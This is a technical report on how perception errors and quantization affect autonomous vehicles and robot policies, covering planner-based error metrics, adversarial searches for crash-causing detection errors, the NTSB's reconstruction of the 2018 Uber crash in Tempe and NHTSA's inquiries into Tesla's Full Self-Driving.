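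Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, object that the size of a change in plan is a poor measure of harm. A car may make a wide detour around a cone that does not exist and lose only a little time. If perception places a real cone slightly out of position, the car may change its path only slightly and hit it. In one recorded scene, a false positive made the car brake with a jerk (rate of change of acceleration) of 76 m/s³, against a usual limit of about 1 m/s³, but the PKL score indicated only a mild change.

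Li and Yang's alternative, TIP, uses the values a planner assigns to outcomes to measure how far an error shifts the planner's preference between the best action and each other action. It reports the worst shift. In one of their examples, a cone stands safely to one side. Driving on has no penalty, hard braking has a penalty of 5 and hitting the cone would have a penalty of 10, so driving on is better by 5. If perception places the cone in the car's path, braking appears better by 5. The preference has shifted by 10, and the score is −10.

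PKL and TIP scored missed obstacles differently for a car moving at 14 m/s, which needed about 30 m to stop. PKL rated a miss as worse the closer the obstacle was. TIP rated a miss at 30 m as worst, because the car would hit an obstacle at 20 or 25 m even if it detected it. Li and Yang also asked ten drivers to compare pairs of scenes that the measures ranked differently. The drivers agreed with TIP over PKL in 61% of comparisons, and with TIP over the nuScenes detection score in 82%. That score combines average precision with errors in properties such as position and direction. It tended to rise throughout one detector's 15 training rounds, whereas PKL and TIP improved little after the seventh.

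TIP does not measure harm directly either. If the penalty for hitting the cone were 100, mistaking a clear path for a blocked one would shift the preference by 100, as would the reverse mistake. Both errors would score −100, although the penalty for a needless stop is 5 and the penalty for a collision is 95 higher than for braking. The ranking of missed obstacles also depends on treating all collisions as equally bad. A car that needs 30 m to stop would lose more than a third of its speed in 20 m, so detecting the nearer obstacle would still make the crash less severe.

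### Patterns of misses in a safety case

PKL and TIP compare plans at one moment, but a tracker can bridge isolated misses. Salay and colleagues therefore define tolerance by the pattern of errors over time. Their method belongs to a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe. For each dangerous scenario, they multiply three probabilities:

P(crash) = P(crash | scenario, pattern) × P(pattern | scenario) × P(scenario)

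The pattern is a sequence of perception errors that could cause a crash in that scenario. For example, a car is braking for a stopped vehicle when the tracker loses the vehicle and the car speeds up again. Physics and simulation showed that an interruption of 0.48 seconds, or five frames at ten frames a second, could be enough to cause a crash. The tracker drops an object only after nine consecutive misses, so the detector has to miss the vehicle in at least 14 frames.

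To estimate how often that happens, Salay and colleagues tested a lidar detector on KITTI, a set of daytime recordings from a small German city in clear summer weather. The detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 crowded ones. They raised these rates to 6.7% and 11.0% to allow for sampling error. A stop from top speed lasts 55 frames. At these rates, if misses are independent, the chance of at least 14 misses during a stop is about 1 in 87,000 in ordinary scenes and 1 in 490 in crowded ones. Weighting these chances by how common each kind of scene is gives about 1 in 10,000 approaches.

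Crowded scenes account for almost 90% of that figure, although the detector did not miss more often in them. The allowance for sampling error is large because there were only 67 frames, and more test data might shrink it.

Distribution shift would matter much more. If it raised the miss rate to 20%, three times the rate assumed for ordinary scenes, the same formula would put the chance of 14 misses at about 1 in 5. The independence assumption is also weak, as Salay and colleagues acknowledge, because a detector that misses an unusual vehicle once will probably keep missing it. If 1 in 1,000 stopped vehicles always went undetected, those vehicles alone would make the dangerous pattern ten times as common as estimated. But the estimate errs towards caution by counting some harmless patterns, such as two separate runs of nine misses.

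### Searching for errors that cause crashes

In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) searched for the least conspicuous errors that would still cause a crash, rather than estimating how often dangerous patterns occur. They tested two planners in the CARLA driving simulator. One planner calculates an optimal path, and the other follows a set path and adjusts its speed to the car ahead. The planners received detections through a tracker, which kept each object for up to a second without a new detection.

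The search first hid one car for an entire drive. If this caused a crash, the search shortened the gap in detections to the minimum that still caused one. It then restored detections at random, with small errors in position and direction, and kept a change if the perception score rose and the crash still happened. Separate searches used two perception scores, the nuScenes detection score and a variant that also penalizes long runs of misses. Both scores have a maximum of 1, and the table gives the results for the variant.

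| Planner and task | Missed detections | Average position error | nuScenes score | Variant score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path follower, behind a car | 63 of 473 | 0.55 m | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Path follower, behind an overtaking car | 35 of 709 | 0.05 m | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Optimizing planner, overtaking | 2 of 341 | 0.21 m | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Optimizing planner, right turn | 6 of 813 | 0.14 m | 0.96 | 0.98 |
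| Optimizing planner, left turn | 1 of 384 | 0.12 m | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Every row of the table describes a crash. In the left turn, a single missed detection caused the crash when combined with position errors averaging 12 cm and direction errors of about 3 degrees. Most of the error sequences scored higher than 99% of the results of BEVFusion, a strong detector, on real nuScenes scenes, so planning failed even though perception scores were high. In one recurring pattern, the errors shifted a car's reported position step by step over several frames, which misled the tracker.

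The search kept only errors that caused crashes, so these results do not give a collision rate. Sadeghi and colleagues also built a statistical model of BEVFusion's errors, under which the harmful sequences were fairly likely. Yet small random changes to a sequence usually prevented the crash, so each dangerous sequence may occupy only a tiny part of the space of possible errors. The total probability of all such sequences is unknown. Before the search, the researchers had tuned the system until 100 random draws from the error model caused no crash in any scenario. Even if they had not tuned the system on those draws, 100 draws without a crash would be compatible with a crash rate of up to about 3%.

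### Realistic errors and a learned planner

Two years later, *EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2025) used real traffic scenes and a more detailed error model. The error model in the CARLA tests altered each object separately and produced no false positives. EMPERROR's network also learns to reproduce false positives and errors that groups of objects share, such as a row of parked cars that all appear turned the wrong way.

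Hanselmann and colleagues tested a planner that had learned to imitate human drivers. It received detected objects, a map, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left", and planned a path for the next three seconds. They used nuScenes recordings rather than a simulator, so the test was open-loop, meaning the car never drove the planned path. They counted a collision when that path crossed the actual path of another object.

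A search then varied the error model's internal variables by up to one, two or three standard deviations from their typical values to find errors that would cause a collision. The table gives the share of scenes with a planned collision.

| Detector imitated | Real detections | Typical modelled errors | Search within 1 SD | Within 2 SD | Within 3 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.40% | 3.56% | 4.27% | 5.09% | 5.88% |
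| BEVFormer | 3.20% | 3.36% | 4.47% | 5.27% | 6.20% |
| StreamPETR | 3.40% | 3.58% | 4.77% | 5.35% | 6.28% |

The largest relative increase was 85%, from 3.36% to 6.20%. On the same scenes, the harmful errors were about the same size as DETR3D's real errors, or smaller. As in the CARLA tests, average accuracy did not predict the harm. The errors mainly affected speed, for example by making the planner brake suddenly or accelerate in stationary traffic.

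A car on the road might not collide this often, because the search selected harmful errors. It would also replan several times in three seconds and could correct a plan based on one bad set of detections. But the test cannot measure how a series of small errors might build up. Hanselmann and colleagues give no collision rate for perfect detections, so it is unclear how much of the original 3.4% comes from perception errors.

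### Quantized robot policies

The driving tests altered a list of objects. Vision-language-action policies have no such list because they turn camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. Quantizing such a policy introduces small errors throughout its network, and whether they matter can be judged only from the robot's movements.

*LoopQ* (Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin, 2026) tested four such policies in more than 180,000 simulated episodes. The standard tasks came from LIBERO, a benchmark for robot arms. LIBERO-plus varies these tasks in seven ways: camera viewpoint, the robot's starting position, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background, sensor noise and object layout. On LIBERO-plus, each quantized policy attempted exactly the same tasks as its 16-bit original.

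The perturbations alone caused most of the drop in success rate. Without quantization, it fell from 96.5% to 86.6% for π0.5, from 93.0% to 78.2% for GR00T N1.5, from 96.6% to 73.0% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 92.7% to 52.5% for UniVLA.

Bukhari and colleagues then compared five ways of quantizing the policies. The simplest rounds each weight to the nearest level. AWQ and GPTQ use sample data to limit the effect of rounding, while ActQuant and QuantVLA were designed for robot policies. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, between the 16-bit policy and selected quantized versions on the same software.

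| Policy | Quantization | Standard tasks | Perturbed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Simple rounding, 4 bits | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| π0.5 | ActQuant, 4 bits | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| π0.5 | Simple rounding, 3 bits | −1.3 | −4.8 |
| π0.5 | ActQuant, 3 bits | −2.5 | −5.3 |
| GR00T N1.5 | QuantVLA, 4 bits | −0.2 | −4.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | ActQuant, 4 bits | −1.3 | −4.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | ActQuant, 3 bits | −1.7 | −8.4 |
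| UniVLA | Simple rounding, 4 bits | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| UniVLA | AWQ, 4 bits | −0.7 | −4.3 |
| UniVLA | GPTQ, 4 bits | +1.5 | −1.5 |

Most of these losses were smaller or absent on standard tasks. QuantVLA hardly affected GR00T on standard tasks, but it lowered performance by 10.8 points when the camera viewpoint changed and by 6.6 when the instruction was reworded. On π0.5, 4-bit ActQuant lowered performance by 6.2 points under each of these changes, and 3-bit ActQuant lowered it by 10.1 points under sensor noise.

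Many quantized versions showed no significant loss. On π0.5 and GR00T, simple rounding, AWQ and GPTQ at 8 or 4 bits stayed within 1.1 points of the original model on perturbed tasks. On OpenVLA-OFT, the same three methods at 4 bits stayed within 1.3 points. The tests could reliably detect differences of about 2 to 2.5 points, so smaller losses remain possible. AWQ and GPTQ were not significantly more robust than simple rounding on any policy.

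### Do small errors flip close decisions?

Bukhari and colleagues suggest that a rounding error too small to change an easy decision can change a close one. Perturbations would make close decisions more common. Cha and colleagues give a similar explanation for image classifiers, whose margins between labels shrink on corrupted images. Success rates at LIBERO-plus's five difficulty levels provide a partial check of Bukhari and colleagues' explanation.

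| Difficulty | GR00T, 16-bit | GR00T, QuantVLA | UniVLA, 16-bit | UniVLA, simple rounding to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.0% | 88.8% | 79.6% | 74.1% |
| 2 | 87.3% | 87.1% | 60.2% | 57.2% |
| 3 | 83.0% | 79.0% | 54.2% | 52.6% |
| 4 | 75.2% | 70.2% | 44.7% | 45.0% |
| 5 | 56.2% | 43.8% | 25.6% | 25.2% |

The GR00T results fit the explanation, since QuantVLA's loss grows to 12.4 points at the hardest level. UniVLA shows the opposite pattern, losing 5.5 points at the easiest level and almost nothing at the two hardest. Both results could fit if UniVLA fails many hard tasks so clearly that rounding has few close decisions left to change. Bukhari and colleagues did not test this directly, which would involve measuring how close each decision was before quantization and checking whether the close ones changed most often.

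Errors measured on recorded images did not predict these results. On π0.5, the average error in the planned movements varied about twentyfold across simple rounding, AWQ and GPTQ, yet their success rates were nearly the same. ActQuant at 4 bits had about the same movement error as AWQ (3.3% versus 3.6%), but only ActQuant lost robustness. This is strong evidence that quantized policies need closed-loop testing.

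### What the quantized policies gained in speed

Quantization reduced memory use by a factor of two to three, but it rarely saved time. Bukhari and colleagues timed quantized versions of π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT. On an Nvidia H100 data-centre processor, every quantized version was slower than the 16-bit original, and each call took 6% to 58% longer with standard software routines. On the smaller L4, 4-bit versions ran 4% to 14% faster if they used 8-bit integer arithmetic. On the Jetson AGX Thor, a computer built for robots, 4-bit versions took 13% to 93% longer.

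When π0.5 was profiled on the H100, the layers chosen for quantization took only 11 of the 131 ms per call, so eliminating their running time would have made the policy only 1.09 times as fast. Compiling the 16-bit policy, which optimizes its code without changing its precision, cut the time per call from 124 to 32 ms.

The success rates in the closed-loop tests reflect the effect of rounding but not of latency. One 4-bit version of π0.5 completed 97.2% of standard tasks and took 435 ms per call, while the original completed 96.5% and took 81 ms. The simulator evidently waits for each command, whereas a real object, such as a rolling cup, would keep moving during the delay.

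### Simulators and software versions

Simulated traffic can also be unrealistically passive. In the CARLA tests, Sadeghi and colleagues calculated the other cars' movements once and kept them fixed, so no other car could brake to avoid a crash. They saw little difference from full simulation, but they had chosen tasks with little interaction between cars. Merging into dense traffic could give different results.

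Tests that add errors to a list of objects also leave out the sensors. The error models in the CARLA and EMPERROR tests were trained on detectors' output on nuScenes, so they cannot be used to predict which errors are likely in weather that nuScenes does not cover. A sequence of errors that is improbable under the model could be common in thick fog. Simulating the sensors is difficult, and Hoss and colleagues argue that real-world tests remain essential because sensors interact with their surroundings in complex ways.

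Any measured tolerance for perception errors also applies only to the software version tested. Li and Yang warn that planner-based scores are comparable only when they come from the same planner. Failing to detect an obstacle at 25 m determines whether a car crashes if it can stop in 20 m, but a car that needs 30 m would crash either way.

Even the program that runs a network can affect a robot's success. Bukhari and colleagues ran the same 16-bit file of π0.5 on two programs. Success rates were nearly equal on standard tasks but differed by 3.7 points on perturbed ones. About half of that gap may come from how the programs handle the random numbers π0.5 uses to generate movements. One program draws new numbers for each call, while the other reuses the same set, which may make the arm repeat a movement that has just failed.

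A small change to a tracker can make a dangerous pattern of misses much more likely, even when the detector stays the same. Suppose an engineer sets the tracker in the stopped-vehicle example to drop objects after three misses instead of nine, so that phantom objects disappear sooner. The dangerous pattern then needs 8 missed frames instead of 14. By the same formula, its estimated chance in ordinary scenes rises from 1 in 87,000 to 1 in 34.

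## Crash investigations and defect records

The rules for when a detection triggers braking can matter as much as the detector. They did in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018, when a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which does not assign blame, reconstructed the crash from the car's recorded data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

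### The last six seconds in Tempe

The car had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. Radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 m away. The table shows how the software labelled her from then on and what path it predicted for her.

| Time before impact | Car's speed | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 19.8 m/s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | 19.9 m/s | Unknown object | Stationary |
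| 4.2 s | 20.0 m/s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | 20.0 m/s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 20.0 m/s | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary and along the left lane by turns |
| 2.6 s | 19.9 m/s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | 19.9 m/s | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 s | 19.6 m/s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
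| 1.2 s | 19.3 m/s | Bicycle | In the car's path |
| 0.2 s | 18.1 m/s | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its tracking history, meaning the positions already recorded for it. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the history and treated the object as new. It assigned no goal to unknown objects and predicted that they would stay where they were.

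Each time the system relabeled the woman, it therefore treated her as stationary again, so it never used more than a short part of her recorded movement at a time. A person walking at an ordinary pace of 1.4 m/s moves 14 cm in a tenth of a second, which measurement error can easily hide, but about 6 m in the 4.4 seconds between the first detection and the emergency.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software classified the woman as a stationary object and planned to pass her on the right. By 1.2 seconds, it had reclassified her as a bicycle in the car's path, and there was no longer room to steer around her. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a jerk above 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it first withheld braking for one second, a rule known as action suppression.

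During that second the car slowed from 19.3 to 18.1 m/s because it was already preparing for a right turn. It covered about 18.7 m of the roughly 22 m between it and the woman. The braking the software was allowed to use could no longer prevent the crash, so it sounded an alarm and planned only a gradual slowdown. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 17.4 m/s (39 mph).

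### How much the second cost

Because of the limit on jerk, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking. A full stop within both limits would have taken about 41 m, and the car was that far from the point of impact roughly 2.2 seconds before the crash. The software detected the emergency a second later, too late to stop the car within those limits.

Braking at once within the same limits would still have reduced the impact speed from 17.4 m/s to about 15.5 m/s. With the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the car would have hit the woman at about 10 m/s, with little more than a third of the energy it had at 17.4 m/s. These estimates leave out any delay in the brakes and the chance that a slower car would have given her time to walk clear. Suppressing braking for one second did the most harm in combination with the low jerk limit.

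Discarding the tracking history probably did more harm than either. When the software first labelled the woman a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, she was about 50 m away. Steady braking at 4 m/s² from that point, much gentler than an emergency stop, would have stopped the car before it reached her.

### Errors the rules were meant to tolerate

Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced action suppression because of false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to. Suppression keeps the car from reacting to a phantom obstacle that disappears within a second, but it also delays the response to every real emergency by a second. That delay is acceptable only if the software recognizes most emergencies early or the operator is ready to act. In Tempe the software recognized the emergency late and the operator was looking down. The software also didn't warn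 the operator when suppression began, so the first alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact.

The NTSB does not record why Uber chose to discard tracking histories. One plausible reason is to avoid mixing up two objects, such as by assigning a bicycle the speed of a car that has just passed it. Discarding histories works while labels are stable. Treating unknown objects as stationary could also stop the car from reacting to every bush or piece of rubbish that seems to move.

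Because of the reset, each change of label caused an error about the pedestrian's movement. Without the reset, the wrong labels might not have mattered much, since the car should avoid a bicycle crossing its path just as it should avoid a pedestrian. Counting detections, as a 3-in-5 rule does, would not have helped, because the sensors detected her and the car tracked her until the crash. A planner-based measure would have been more likely to reveal the problem than a score for how accurately bounding boxes are placed.

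Volvo, which built the car, had fitted it with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking. These might have helped, but both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. In some respects, Uber's own emergency braking was less capable than the system it replaced.

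### Distribution shift or design omission?

Uber's software did not assign a goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still use their speed to predict that they would cross, but only if it kept detecting them and classifying them as pedestrians, and it never classified this woman as one.

Uber knew that pedestrians crossed away from crosswalks. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers, and their training included dummies that stepped into the road. But the company had not prepared its software for this hazard. That part of the failure was a design omission, and more accurate perception under distribution shift would not have supplied the missing goal.

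Distribution shift may have contributed to the unstable labels if a person in dark clothes pushing a bicycle at night, seen from the side, was rare in the training data. The NTSB does not describe the training data, so this is a guess. Darkness alone is a poor explanation because the labels that kept changing came from lidar, which provides its own light.

The two explanations are compatible. A distribution shift may have caused the label errors, and the design made them dangerous. If so, this was a robustness failure in which the system's ability to tolerate label errors mattered more than the errors themselves.

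### The operator and the NTSB's findings

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone, which was streaming a television show, distracted her throughout the trip. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her last downward glance began about six seconds before impact and lasted five. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and begin to react in time to prevent the crash.

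The NTSB also listed contributing factors. Uber had assessed risks and supervised its operators poorly, and had done too little about automation complacency, the loss of attention that comes with watching a system that rarely fails. The pedestrian had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Arizona had supervised automated vehicle testing too loosely.

Complacency is a particular problem when a person is the last safeguard. According to research the NTSB cites, people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so the safeguard weakens as the software improves. Uber had also cut the crew from two operators to one about five months before the crash, and its supervisors seldom checked video from the driver-facing camera.

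When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had removed action suppression, and its cars braked hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe. The software kept an object's tracking history when the label changed, and it could predict a pedestrian crossing anywhere. Volvo's safety systems stayed on. Each car again carried two people, and a camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

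Uber reported no increase in false alarms after these changes, but by then it was driving a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. The Tempe car had been travelling at about 45 mph. False alarms are easier to tolerate at the lower speed, and a slower car can wait longer for better evidence because it needs less distance to stop. The result is therefore weak evidence that Uber could have removed the rule at the original speed.

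### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

The NTSB had second-by-second data about one crash. A current US inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) covers millions of cars but has published much less about each crash. FSD is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone and steers and brakes while the driver supervises. When Tesla began to stop using radar in mid-2021, it added degradation detection, software meant to warn the driver when the cameras' view becomes too poor.

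The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened preliminary evaluation PE24031 in October 2024 in response to four reported crashes. In one of them, a 2021 Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian (*Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*). The agency's March 2026 closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal.

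NHTSA writes that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, in which FSD again warned the driver late or not at all. In each of those, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

These are the agency's observations about particular crashes. NHTSA's documents still describe the safety defect in FSD as an "alleged defect". In March 2026 the agency moved the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3.2 million cars, up from 2.4 million. In its opening summary (NHTSA, 2026), the agency extends its concern to the updated version of degradation detection and adds six incidents for study.

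Tesla began to develop that update on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which is a weaker claim than that it would have prevented them. The summary gives no such estimate for the other six. When the new stage opened, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

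Degradation detection also relies on learned perception, and it produces both false negatives and false positives. Suppose the cameras are dangerously impaired in one of every 1,000 minutes of driving, and the detector catches 95% of those minutes but also gives a false warning in 1% of the other minutes. Only about 9% of its warnings would then be correct, and drivers might soon ignore them. A designer could raise the warning threshold or make the warning less intrusive, but either change could leave a driver in real fog unaware that the cameras are impaired.

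### The case for cameras alone

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes two reasons that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has given for dropping radar. He said that "vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio). He also said that because people drive with eyes and brains, cameras and artificial neural networks are the natural route to a system that can drive anywhere.

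The first reason may be sound in familiar conditions, because adding radar can make decisions worse if it disagrees with an accurate camera system and is usually the one in error. But adding radar can improve decisions in fog, which can impair all the cameras at once and affects radar much less. A fair test would compare the designs with and without radar in both clear weather and fog, and NHTSA has asked Tesla for any such comparisons.

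People drive by sight, so it is possible, but that doesn't establish that Tesla's cameras and software match human vision in glare, and people crash in fog too.

In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla said that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the loss of vision caused by glare. Better use of the light that reaches a camera could plausibly help with glare, but it would be less useful in thick fog or dust, which scatters or blocks much of the light before it arrives.

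On 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) which hardware and software versions use photon counting, how far away FSD can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare, and how much time passes between the loss of visibility and the warning. It also asked why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime.

In one request, NHTSA asks for all emails, tests and meeting notes related to a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The letter does not describe the document's contents, so readers cannot tell from it what Tesla knew or concluded.

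Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reported that the engineering analysis was still under way after mid-October. No recall or public reply from Tesla was apparent. As of December 2026, the investigation was last known to be open, with no finding of a defect.

### The cost of braking for nothing

NHTSA has also investigated possible false alarms like those Uber worried about. In February 2022 it opened an inquiry into sudden braking by Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y, which drivers call "phantom braking". *Unexpected Brake Activation* (NHTSA, 2022) reports 354 complaints over nine months among an estimated 416,000 cars. Drivers alleged that their cars braked at highway speed without warning, sometimes repeatedly during one trip.

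The inquiry grew to cover 695,000 cars and about 25,900 reports, excluding duplicates, or about 37 reports for every 1,000 cars. Tesla had received most of the reports. In a typical report, the car slowed by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds with nothing in the lane ahead. Many reports mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. NHTSA identified no collisions.

The agency closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla. Its closing summary, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (NHTSA, 2026), cites a low demonstrated hazard, since cars stayed in their lanes and drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator. Reports had also become rare, with 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The agency adds that closing the case is not a finding that no defect exists.

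The speeds involved explain why so little harm followed. A car that loses 15 mph (6.7 m/s) over two seconds brakes at about 3.4 m/s². If the driver behind does nothing, the gap shrinks by 6.7 m in that time, which is less than the normal distance between cars on a highway. The tolerance for error therefore depended partly on the distance other drivers kept, and a car following 5 m behind would have hit the braking car unless its driver reacted.

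A false emergency stop would be more dangerous than phantom braking, so the mild record of phantom braking does not show that such stops are harmless. At the 7 m/s² that Uber allowed, the gap to the car behind would shrink by 14 m in two seconds. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many followed unnecessary braking, so the figure does not show whether Uber's concern was justified.

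Tesla's complaint and field data partly coincided with the change to cameras alone in 2021. Publicity also affected the number of complaints, which rose around a recall, news reports and the opening of the inquiry itself. The timing therefore suggests, but does not prove, that the change contributed to the false braking.

A system tuned to brake less often for shadows could also brake less often for cars half hidden by glare. In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for the counts of false positives and false negatives for every public update since April 2023 that aimed to reduce false braking in poor visibility, along with any trade-offs Tesla observed. Without those figures, a link between less false braking and more missed vehicles remains a hypothesis.

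### What crash records can and cannot establish

A detailed record can show how one failure led to the next. In Tempe, Uber gave investigators data that let them follow each label, prediction and change of speed. A list of collisions alone might have suggested that the car had failed to detect a pedestrian and needed a better detector.

Public records of other crashes often contain much less detail. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, describes a fatal crash for which Tesla reported in a filing that driver assistance was engaged, with details redacted. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe similar filings. "Engaged" means that the system was on, which does not show that it caused the crash.

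Sometimes it is uncertain whether the driving system was even on. In October 2026 a Tesla drove through a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD) on, but Digital Trends reports that investigators had not confirmed this.

Crash records also cannot give a crash rate without a measure of exposure, such as miles driven. To use invented figures, nine crashes would be about one per 1.1 million miles if FSD had covered 10 million miles in poor visibility, but about one per 111 million if it had covered a billion. In its letter, NHTSA asks for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help, but not for mileage by weather. A fair comparison would also need the crash rate of human drivers in the same conditions.

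The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. The records also exclude near misses, including those in which a driver noticed the fog and took over. They do not count the times when a rule such as action suppression prevented an unnecessary swerve.

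Experiments and simulations can test what another design would have done. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements in the Tempe crash with its own emergency braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so they left out the errors that matter most for learned perception.

Uber also simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which recognized the pedestrian at about 88 m and braked in time. Uber had changed several parts of the software by then, so the result does not show which change made the difference, and the engineers already knew which crash they had to prevent. Thatcham Research, a British organization, provided better evidence by driving a standard Volvo of the same model towards a moving dummy with a bicycle on a closed course. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed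 considerably before hitting it.

None of these cases shows that a faster, less accurate model caused a crash. The NTSB did not identify a compressed network or slow processing as a factor in Tempe, and the one-second delay was a deliberate rule. Tesla removed a sensor, but the published documents do not give saving computing time as a reason, or show whether cars with older computers run smaller networks. To show that using a faster model caused a crash, an investigator would need the sensor recording from the crash, the model that was running and a slower model. The investigator would then have to show that the slower model would have produced the right output early enough for the car to act.
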